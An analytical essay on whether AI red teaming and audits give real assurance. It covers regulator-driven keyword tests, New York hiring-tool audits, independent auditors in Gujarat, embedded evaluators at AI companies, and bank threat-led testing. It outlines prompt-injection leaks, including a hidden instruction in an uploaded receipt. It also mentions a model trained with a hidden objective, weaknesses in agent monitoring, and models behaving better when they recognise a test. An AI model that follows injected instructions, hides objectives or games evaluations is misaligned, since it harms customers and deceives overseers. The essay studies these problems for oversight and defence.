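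Some managers interfered with the test. A red teamer at an outside contractor recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team attacked an AI system for predicting the weather and got it to produce fake disaster reports, which the leaders at first thought might make good publicity. The team also broke into the underlying system and paused its connected weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

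A company that stops a test because it is succeeding can still say that it red-teamed its product, which is an example of policy-practice decoupling. Red teamers are often in a poor position to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But the managers in these stories seem to have worried about cost and delay rather than a regulator, so a company that tests entirely by choice could behave the same way.

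The influence of regulators is clearer in tests based on keywords. One interviewee, an expert in risk management, helped test a chatbot that a government body had developed. Government agencies and firms that monitor online content had compiled a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and he wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a similar list to check an AI that comments on users' posts. One member said they discussed only their assigned keywords and had no broader goal.

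A team can cover every item on such a list and still miss most of what could go wrong. The customer-service agent that gave away Salesforce records would probably have passed, because a customer's name and phone number are not banned words. As a test of safety, the list is a clear case of means-ends decoupling, but it may work quite well if the authorities mainly want to keep certain words out of public view.

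An engineer at an e-commerce company was the most candid about regulators, saying that they were unlikely to single her company out because safety violations were common in the industry, and that the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience. She said her company would not be the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". This is policy-practice decoupling, because the company publicly accepts rules it plans to fall short of.

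Her strategy makes sense if regulators punish only the worst offender. A company then needs to be only slightly better than its weakest competitor, and if that competitor gets worse, everyone else can too. The strategy would fail if regulators inspected companies at random and punished any that fell below a fixed standard.

Ren and colleagues call this attitude "organizational mediocracy", but their study can't show how common it is. Only one interviewee described aiming for second-last place. The team recruited interviewees through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and five were university researchers. Nobody checked the interviewees' accounts with their employers. All of them worked in China, where the rules they described were largely about what an AI may say. A duty to make systems resilient to attack, like the EU's, might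 lead to different tests. The study also had no comparison group of companies without a regulator, which might have tested even less.

### The 2024 warning about security theatre

Researchers in the United States had already suspected that red teaming served partly to calm regulators. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat and OpenAI's test of GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers.

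The aims were often vague. Several companies asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping they would explore many kinds of risk, but testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to break. The term "red teaming" covered both tasks of 30 to 50 minutes, typical for paid members of the public and conference visitors, and the six or seven months of testing that two of the companies did before release.

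Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the publication of a full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed its complete cost. The testers had some good reasons for secrecy, such as not giving attackers ideas, but readers could not tell which risks the testers had left out.

Companies also often didn't explain what they had fixed after the tests or whether the fixes worked. This was a bigger problem than their decisions to release the models. All six exercises found problems and none led a company to withhold its model, but that alone proves little, since a company can fix a flaw before release, and one that cancelled a model might never publish the test. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company announces the test as an assurance but gives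 no details.

They concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. But in every exercise, red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that other evaluations seemed to have missed, and they accepted that companies might be doing good work in private. Vague aims and hurried testers point to means-ends decoupling. When a company promised repairs, outsiders could not tell whether it had failed to make them (policy-practice decoupling) or had made repairs that didn't work.

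Lawmakers and companies have since dealt with some of these complaints:

| Complaint in 2024 | What has changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague aims | The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to match the abilities of likely attackers | Each company still decides which risks are acceptable |
| No reporting standard | Article 55 of the AI Act requires the same developers to document adversarial tests | Article 55 doesn't make them publish the results, and vendors count successes differently |
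| Unclear follow-up | Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and the White House accord calls for repairs | The accord is voluntary, and a commercial test report may not show whether anyone fixed a flaw |

The progress is mostly limited to the most advanced models. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on one of them can still announce it has red-teamed the product without explaining what it tested, found or fixed.

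Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a more general version of the complaint in *Security practices in AI development*, arguing that the public and regulators came to accept claims of safety because companies had visible safety routines, not because the tools were good enough to support the claims. Imperfect tools can still make models safer. As Spelda and Stritecky describe, developers retrain models on the prompts that red teamers find, which can remove at least some of the flaws.

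### New York's audits of hiring tools

Researchers can study how companies respond to mandatory AI testing in New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The audits are statistical and don't involve attacking the system, so they aren't red teaming. But as with red teaming done to satisfy a regulator, companies have reasons to do as little as possible or to hide a bad result.

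An audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6 (30 ÷ 50). American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it may be violating others.

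In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that gives more weight to a recruiter's opinion may not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

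Several auditors interviewed for a related study said that employers covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is policy-practice decoupling, and it may have been the cheaper choice. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuous violation, while a published audit with a low ratio could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. A company that records a serious red-team finding but doesn't fix the flaw has a similar reason to keep the record private.

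Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which would fit with employers hiding bad results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this percentage would be higher than the share of low ratios in any case. Even so, many employers were evidently willing to publish some unfavourable figures.

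The same study shows how an audit can follow the rules and reveal almost nothing. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little data on real applicants, and some audits used scores from a random number generator. Random scores give large groups nearly equal results whatever the real tool does, so the ratio will be close to 1. This is a very clear case of means-ends decoupling. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data of any kind, but audits based on real applicants had problems too. Employers can pool data with other employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or no information about its own hiring.

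Missing data was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. If the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the share would be 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the sex or ethnicity of the vast majority of applicants.

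The city did little to correct any of this. New York State's Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had a workbook for such checks but hadn't used it, which is policy-practice decoupling on the regulator's side. It also relied on public complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

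The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, the agency now has more staff, more money and a commissioner known for tough enforcement, and its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The low figures from 2023, when nobody enforced the law, may therefore be a poor guide to what strict enforcement could achieve.

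### Is a weak duty better than none?

If no rule required testing, many companies might not do it. In HackerOne's survey, most security teams did not test continuously even for prompt injection. A keyword list is a poor test, but it may be the only one some companies would run.

The danger is that careful companies will cut back to the legal minimum. Suppose 40 of 100 companies test thoroughly by choice and find 60% of their serious flaws, while the other 60 don't test. If all of them have the same number of flaws, they find 24% overall. A new law then requires a basic test that finds 20%:

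- If the careful companies continue as before, the overall share rises to 36% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%).
- If they all cut back to the basic test, it falls to 20%.

In this example the law does harm only if more than three-quarters of the careful companies cut back. The figures are invented, but a weak duty will generally help most where few companies already test. The calculation leaves out the effect on customers, who may trust a product too much because it passed the legal test.

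There are some signs that outside requirements change what companies do. One red teamer in China tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually, partly by flooding it with tricky questions. The first results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, and this "brought a lot of pressure". Apple is not a regulator, but it can keep a product from customers, and its standard made the red team's results matter more. Ren and colleagues don't report whether the app improved.

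In New York, even the employers that kept their audits private had paid to learn how their tools treated applicants, and they may have acted on the results. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also avoided them, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the tools may be just as biased and don't have to be audited.

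A legal minimum can also shape what auditors sell. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their audit firm adapted its broader method to the law's specific requirements and built software to automate the adapted version. This makes compliance easier, but an employer that buys only the legal version may get a narrower audit than the firm could provide. The work also exposed weaknesses in the law, which they published to help other cities and states write better ones.

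Gerchick and colleagues likewise recommend that future laws require a public archive of all audits, the version number of each tool and checks for bias against more groups. The New York agency has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, so it will no longer have to rely on the published summary. A regulator of red teaming could raise its minimum requirements in the same way, by replacing a fixed keyword list with attacks that testers devise for each product and by watching some of those attacks. But somebody has to notice that the old requirements are too weak, which in New York took more than two years and the work of outside researchers and state auditors.

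## Who chooses, pays and admits the tester

New York employers choose and pay their own bias auditors, and most companies that want a red-team test choose and pay their own testers. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when companies lose that choice. Although it concerned factory pollution, it is the best available evidence on whether independent auditors make a difference.

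### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement over two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, this was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. It involved 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 240 kept the usual system. The other 233 got a new one:

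- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so no plant could pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent agencies returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest people.

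Plants in the new system then polluted less. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, their emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The reduction is modest, but few studies of any kind of audit have shown an effect on what the audit was meant to improve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so honest reports probably reduced emissions because the plants expected someone to act on them.

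The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got nearly all of them together. A company that pays its red team a fixed fee but still chooses the team may not get the same result.

### What carries over to red teaming

A second red team can repeat a successful attack, just as anyone with the right instrument can repeat a pollution reading, so back-checks would expose a vendor that invented or exaggerated its findings. But a company that wants to look safe is tempted to hire a vendor that finds little, and nobody can replay an attack that the vendor never thought of. If a second team gets the customer-service agent to leak records after the first team failed, the first team may have been lazy, less skilled or unlucky. There were fewer innocent explanations when an auditor in Gujarat reported half the true emissions.

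Random assignment is also riskier when skill varies so much. A company could get testers who are good at making chatbots say offensive things but have never attacked an agent that can open a database. A better approach would be to draw the tester at random from a list of teams that have proved they can do this kind of work.

Gujarat also had a law that required plants to accept audits, and a regulator that read the results. Most companies that deploy a chatbot face neither, so it isn't obvious who would run the pool. A large customer could do part of the job. For example, a bank about to buy a chatbot could choose the red team, pay it directly and deduct the cost from the price it offers the supplier. The supplier would still have to let the testers in, but it couldn't pick a lenient one.

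### Testing the testers with planted flaws

The card industry's council tests its scanning companies with planted flaws, and the same method could measure a red team's skill. The organiser would build a copy of a deployed system with invented customer records, add flaws and count how many the red-team vendor finds. The vendor should think it is doing an ordinary job, because it might otherwise send its best people.

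Software engineers call this error seeding, and they also use it to estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose a vendor finds 14 of 20 planted flaws (70%) and 7 real ones that the organiser didn't know about. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 10 real flaws (7 ÷ 0.7), and the vendor missed about 3. The estimate is rough, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 46% to 88%. With that range alone, the vendor could have missed between about 1 and 8 real flaws.

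The method fails if the planted flaws are too easy to find. A secret password in the system prompt is easy to plant and find, while a leak like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot happens only if several safeguards fail in sequence.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind with commercial AI red-team vendors, so buyers have no independent figures on how much any vendor misses. Anthropic ran a similar test for research in 2025. It trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could send the model prompts but couldn't examine its training data or internal workings. One experiment with four teams proves little, but it suggests that a skilled tester may fail without enough access.

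### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies began giving outsiders unusually deep access in 2026. Anthropic has admitted six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and supplies them with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this access "employee-like" and encourages its staff to talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

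OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too, in September. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

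The other two have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
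|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
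| Further limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May the assessor discuss the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no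 standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Under the rule about conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this until OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers would have to guess what it was.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix findings before they become public. A short delay protects users if criminals could exploit the flaw and the company can repair it. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that the company's tests are poor, because publishing that helps an attacker much less.

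Still, OpenAI's assessors have more freedom than they used to. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and the contract excerpts it released required written approval. Apollo and Transluce now control their own reports, apart from the restrictions in the table. Transluce will also give an unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management.

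This kind of access has already led to repairs. METR (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and some have since been fixed. OpenAI extended its own monitoring after a similar exercise.

### Independence without payment

Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the company it assesses, though both get free use of the company's models or computers. The lack of payment removes one of the conflicts of interest that Duflo and colleagues tackled in Gujarat. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back.

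METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic shows how much this matters. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, but the terms let it redact any non-public information. Those terms would raise the same problems for a red team attacking a product. In October, Anthropic announced narrower terms that limit redactions to preset categories, and these may work better.

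Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes three other details from METR's account. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers know all this only because METR disclosed it, which is a good sign. But the last detail is another form of the Gujarat problem, in which the tester depends on the company for access instead of a fee.

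Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison fails on this point because a bank can't remove its examiner.

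Gyges is right about authority, but a tester without it can still be honest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold, and it published this while it depended on Anthropic for access. A captured evaluator would probably have left out the point about the threshold. But METR can't make Anthropic respond.

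### Testers whom nobody invited

Some testers can work without being paid or invited. The students who searched New York employers' websites for bias audits needed no permission because the pages were public. But a researcher who tried the Salesforce attack on a real company's agent could end up reading real customers' details. That might break hacking laws, data-protection rules or the product's terms of use, even if the researcher reported the flaw the same day.

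In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helps, but it isn't law, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It is also unclear whether it protects someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, since these may not count as security flaws. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith testing.

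In return, a company can reasonably ask testers, for example, to use test accounts where possible, stop once they have proven the flaw and notify the company before publishing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm. It treats a security vulnerability much as conventional security researchers would, provided the flaw is reproducible, attackers could exploit it and a specific fix exists. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category, partly because they may have no single fix to wait for.

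Safe harbours cost less than embedding a team for months, and they let in people the company would never have chosen. But uninvited testers usually can't see an agent's permissions or internal records, so they are more likely to find a leak than to explain it. They also choose what to test, so a dangerous system may go untested because it is dull.

### The British plan for an assurance market

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how the British government hoped to get more and better outside assessors. The department counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market.

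The government planned to bring experts together to write a code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs, as first steps towards a recognised profession. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A professional body could strike off careless red teamers, but clients would still choose and pay their testers, as they do in accountancy. A register would do more good if candidates had to find planted flaws to join it. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its plans may change.

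### Cost, secrecy and too few testers

Independent testing costs more, but back-checks, in which the organiser repeats some of the tests, need not double the cost. Suppose a careful test costs $30,000 and the organiser repeats one in five at the same price, which raises the average cost to $36,000. If a repeat exposes a careless test 70% of the time, a vendor that skimps on one job has only a 14% chance of being caught (0.2 × 0.7), but one that skimps on ten jobs has a 78% chance (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Vendors that want to stay on the list would have to take that risk seriously. For a small shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours, even $30,000 is far too much, and it would be better to spend the money on limiting what the chatbot can do.

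Secrecy is a harder problem for the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic says that some of what its evaluators see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, which is surely true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. An accountant can keep a client's books private because accountants agree on how to read them. Without such agreement, outsiders who can't see the evidence have little more than the evaluator's reputation to rely on.

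Cotra's argument is persuasive for that kind of risk, but much of it doesn't apply to an ordinary customer-service agent. A tester can get a clear answer on whether the agent shows one customer another's order, and can report it without revealing how anyone built the underlying model. The company has good reason to hide the exact attack until it has fixed the flaw, but no comparable reason to hide that the attack worked, how many attempts it took or what data it exposed, at least from a customer deciding whether to rely on the product.

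Testers are in short supply. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Earlier in the year it had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Sharing an evaluator makes the results easier to compare, but it also means that several companies depend on the judgement of the same few people. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that assessors need specialised expertise and stable funding. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

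When skilled testers are scarce, it makes sense to assign them first to the systems that could do the most harm. Scarcity is still a poor reason to let each company pick its own tester. If only ten teams in a country can competently attack an agent with access to medical records, a hospital can still draw one of them at random. The list of testers would also grow faster if newcomers could earn a place by finding planted flaws, since they wouldn't need a famous name or friends at an AI company to get their first job.

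## What is tested, how often, and what follows a finding

Even an excellent red team does little to protect customers if the company lets it attack only a demonstration copy, or ignores what it finds. Financial regulators have spent more than ten years working out how to avoid these problems when testing large banks. They test ordinary computer systems, but much of their method would also suit an AI agent that can open customer records.

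### How threat-led tests work

A threat-led test copies the methods of attackers likely to target the organisation, instead of working through a list of controls. British regulators have run such tests since 2014 under the CBEST scheme. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important financial firms to undergo them, normally at least once every three years. The EU's rules follow an older testing framework, TIBER-EU, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

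The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* describes the British process:

1. The regulator tells a firm to take the test and identifies the important services to attack. The firm forms a small control group of senior people, who keep the test secret from other staff.
2. An intelligence provider spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the firm, how they operate and what they could learn about it from outside. It turns this into attack scenarios.
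3. Accredited testers plan and carry out the attacks over about 14 weeks. They attack the systems that the firm really uses, unless there are legal or ethical obstacles.
4. The testers explain how far they got, and what else they could have done with more time and money.
5. The firm writes a plan for repairs, and its supervisor follows them for six to twelve months or longer.

If the testers get stuck, the control group can let them through to the next stage, and the report records this help. The same approach would work well for AI agents. If a red team can't fool the model in the time available, it could ask the company to assume that someone eventually will, and then test what a fooled agent could do with its tools. This would show whether the model's refusals are the only thing protecting customers' data.

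The Bank of England stresses that CBEST is "not a pass/fail test", so the firm has less reason to want weak testers, though it may still want to look good to the regulator. The testers therefore have to tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm left vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its security staff, manipulated the report or pressed for a good result. The contractor in China whose boss hinted that he should let the defenders win had no such regulator to tell.

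The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) is more specific. It requires an attack phase of at least 12 weeks and at least three scenarios, no more than one of which may rest on a hypothetical threat. Together, the scenarios must threaten service availability, data accuracy and the secrecy of information. Within ten weeks of the attack phase ending, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together so the defenders can see what they missed.

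Afterwards the authority issues an attestation, which the European Central Bank explains is confirmation that the firm conducted the test according to the rules. It has to include the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the number of days of active testing and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include any results, so a bank that stopped none of the attacks could get the same attestation as one that stopped them all.

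This is reasonable because the supervisor separately receives the findings and the repair plan, as long as readers know what the attestation means. A customer who takes the attestation as proof of good security makes the same mistake as someone who trusts a chatbot because a red team tested it.

### What supervisors have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. These were steps in an attack, such as getting into the network or moving from one system to another. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures, but large financial firms with plenty of money for security evidently still have many weaknesses.

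Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks didn't properly check who was calling, and some systems lacked the latest security updates. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) lists much the same problems. The overlap doesn't prove that firms ignore their test results, because the two reviews cover different rounds of testing and don't name the firms. To find out, the regulators would have to publish how many weaknesses from a firm's previous test were still there at its next one.

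The 2025 review also maps its findings onto NIST's cybersecurity framework. The Bank of England includes references for each group of weaknesses to help firms find guidance, but it calls them indicative and doesn't expect firms to use the framework. This is a modest and sensible use of mapping, since the testers have already attacked the live system and nobody counts how many framework entries the testers filled.

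Regulators call CBEST "highly effective", but neither review compares later breaches at tested and untested firms. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because regulators select firms whose failure could harm the whole financial system, and these firms also attract capable attackers. The reviews are good evidence that threat-led tests find real weaknesses, but it is still unclear whether the tests reduce breaches.

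### What random inspections achieved

Workplace safety offers better evidence on outcomes. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces could make inspections seem to cause accidents. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that match similar workplaces can give highly inaccurate results. But California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random.

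*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures cover the same injuries, the average cost per injury fell by about 19% (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81), so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms cut jobs or were more likely to close.

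*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's summary of the study, reports that the researchers compared how injuries changed in the two groups. This helps rule out the possibility that the inspected workplaces were simply safer from the start.

The study compares inspection with no inspection, and random selection makes that comparison trustworthy. It doesn't show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones. The 9% reduction in injuries is also weak evidence of how many leaks a red-team test would prevent, because an inspector can see a missing guard on a saw, whereas a red team may need weeks to find a way to make an agent leak data.

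Random selection could still improve companies' incentives. If a regulator can test 50 of 1,000 companies a year and works through them in a known order, a company that has just been tested can relax for almost 20 years. If the regulator instead draws 50 names at random each year, that company has a 5% chance of being tested again the next year, the same as every other company. A 5% chance may not worry a careless company, so the regulator would also need serious penalties or a way to test more companies.

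### When to test again

How long a new flaw goes undiscovered depends on how often testers look and how many flaws they miss. Suppose a company introduces a flaw at a random moment, and each test has an independent 70% chance of finding it. Yearly tests will find the flaw after about 11 months on average (12 × (1 ÷ 0.7 − 0.5) ≈ 11), while tests every three months will find it after just under three months on average.

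Testing after each important change would be faster still. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, sent a *Response to Consultation* to an international body of financial regulators. It lists what should lead to a new assessment, including a different model, system prompt, tool, data source or permission, a new kind of customer, or a serious incident. AIUC generally recommends retesting only what the change affects, provided the company being assessed can show that the rest is unaffected.

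Access to customers' invoices would justify another two weeks of test attacks on the agent that gave away Salesforce records, because a successful attacker could then steal something new. After a smaller change, such as a new greeting, the company could just rerun old attacks automatically and save its human testers for new tools and permissions.

How well a rule like this works depends on how the company defines an important change. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says that one control in AIUC's certificate calls for internal testing before deployment for "system changes requiring formal review or approval". A company could avoid many tests by requiring formal review or approval for very few changes.

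The company also can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, such as Microsoft's repair of Copilot on Microsoft's servers. Contracts could require suppliers to announce such changes, but regular tests are still useful when nobody reports a change, or when the system stays the same but attackers get better. CBEST combines several of these approaches. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that regulators can order a test as part of their regular supervision or after an incident.

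### Unannounced tests

The European Commission wants tests of banks to be secret because staff who expect an attack are likely to be more alert. An AI company that expected a test could also make its filters stricter for a week, switch to a more careful model or have extra people watch the agent's actions. A tester who uses an ordinary customer account without warning is more likely to see what a criminal would see. Secrecy may also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better in response, though a strange enough prompt could still reveal the test.

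The Commission lists system crashes and the loss or disclosure of data among the dangers of unannounced attacks on live systems, so the control group knows about the test and can suspend it. A company with a customer-service agent could reduce the risk by adding invented customers to its real database and telling testers to steal only their records. The test would still use the real agent and its permissions, but a successful attack wouldn't expose real customers' data.

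Tests of banks also show that a surprise test can be prepared with others in advance. The regulator, the testers and the control group spend months agreeing on the scope and the risks, and only the defenders are surprised.

### From a finding to a working fix

For each finding in a DORA test, the bank has to give the regulator a description of the weakness, its root cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, the staff or department responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. This is much more than a framework label contains, and it makes delays easier to notice. A PCI assessor told Stevens and colleagues that many companies leave flaws until the month before the next audit, which is harder to do when a company has to state who will fix each flaw and by when.

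Surprisingly, the list doesn't include a retest. The Bank of England advises firms to check that repairs work in practice and reduce their exposure. It also warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, so similar problems return.

Suppose testers get an agent to leak data by hiding an instruction in an uploaded receipt, and an engineer adds a filter that blocks the wording they used. If the testers repeat the same attacks, all of them will fail. Testing new variants takes a little more work, but if 6% of reworded attacks still succeed, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 50 variants will get through (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

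The record below describes an invented finding at an invented retailer. It keeps the framework labels but adds the details needed to fix the flaw and check the repair.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agent showed a customer another customer's address and order after reading a hidden instruction in an uploaded receipt |
| System | Live agent, version 4.2, with permission to read all order records |
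| Test | 3 March 2026; two testers, English and Spanish; 12 of 200 attempts succeeded |
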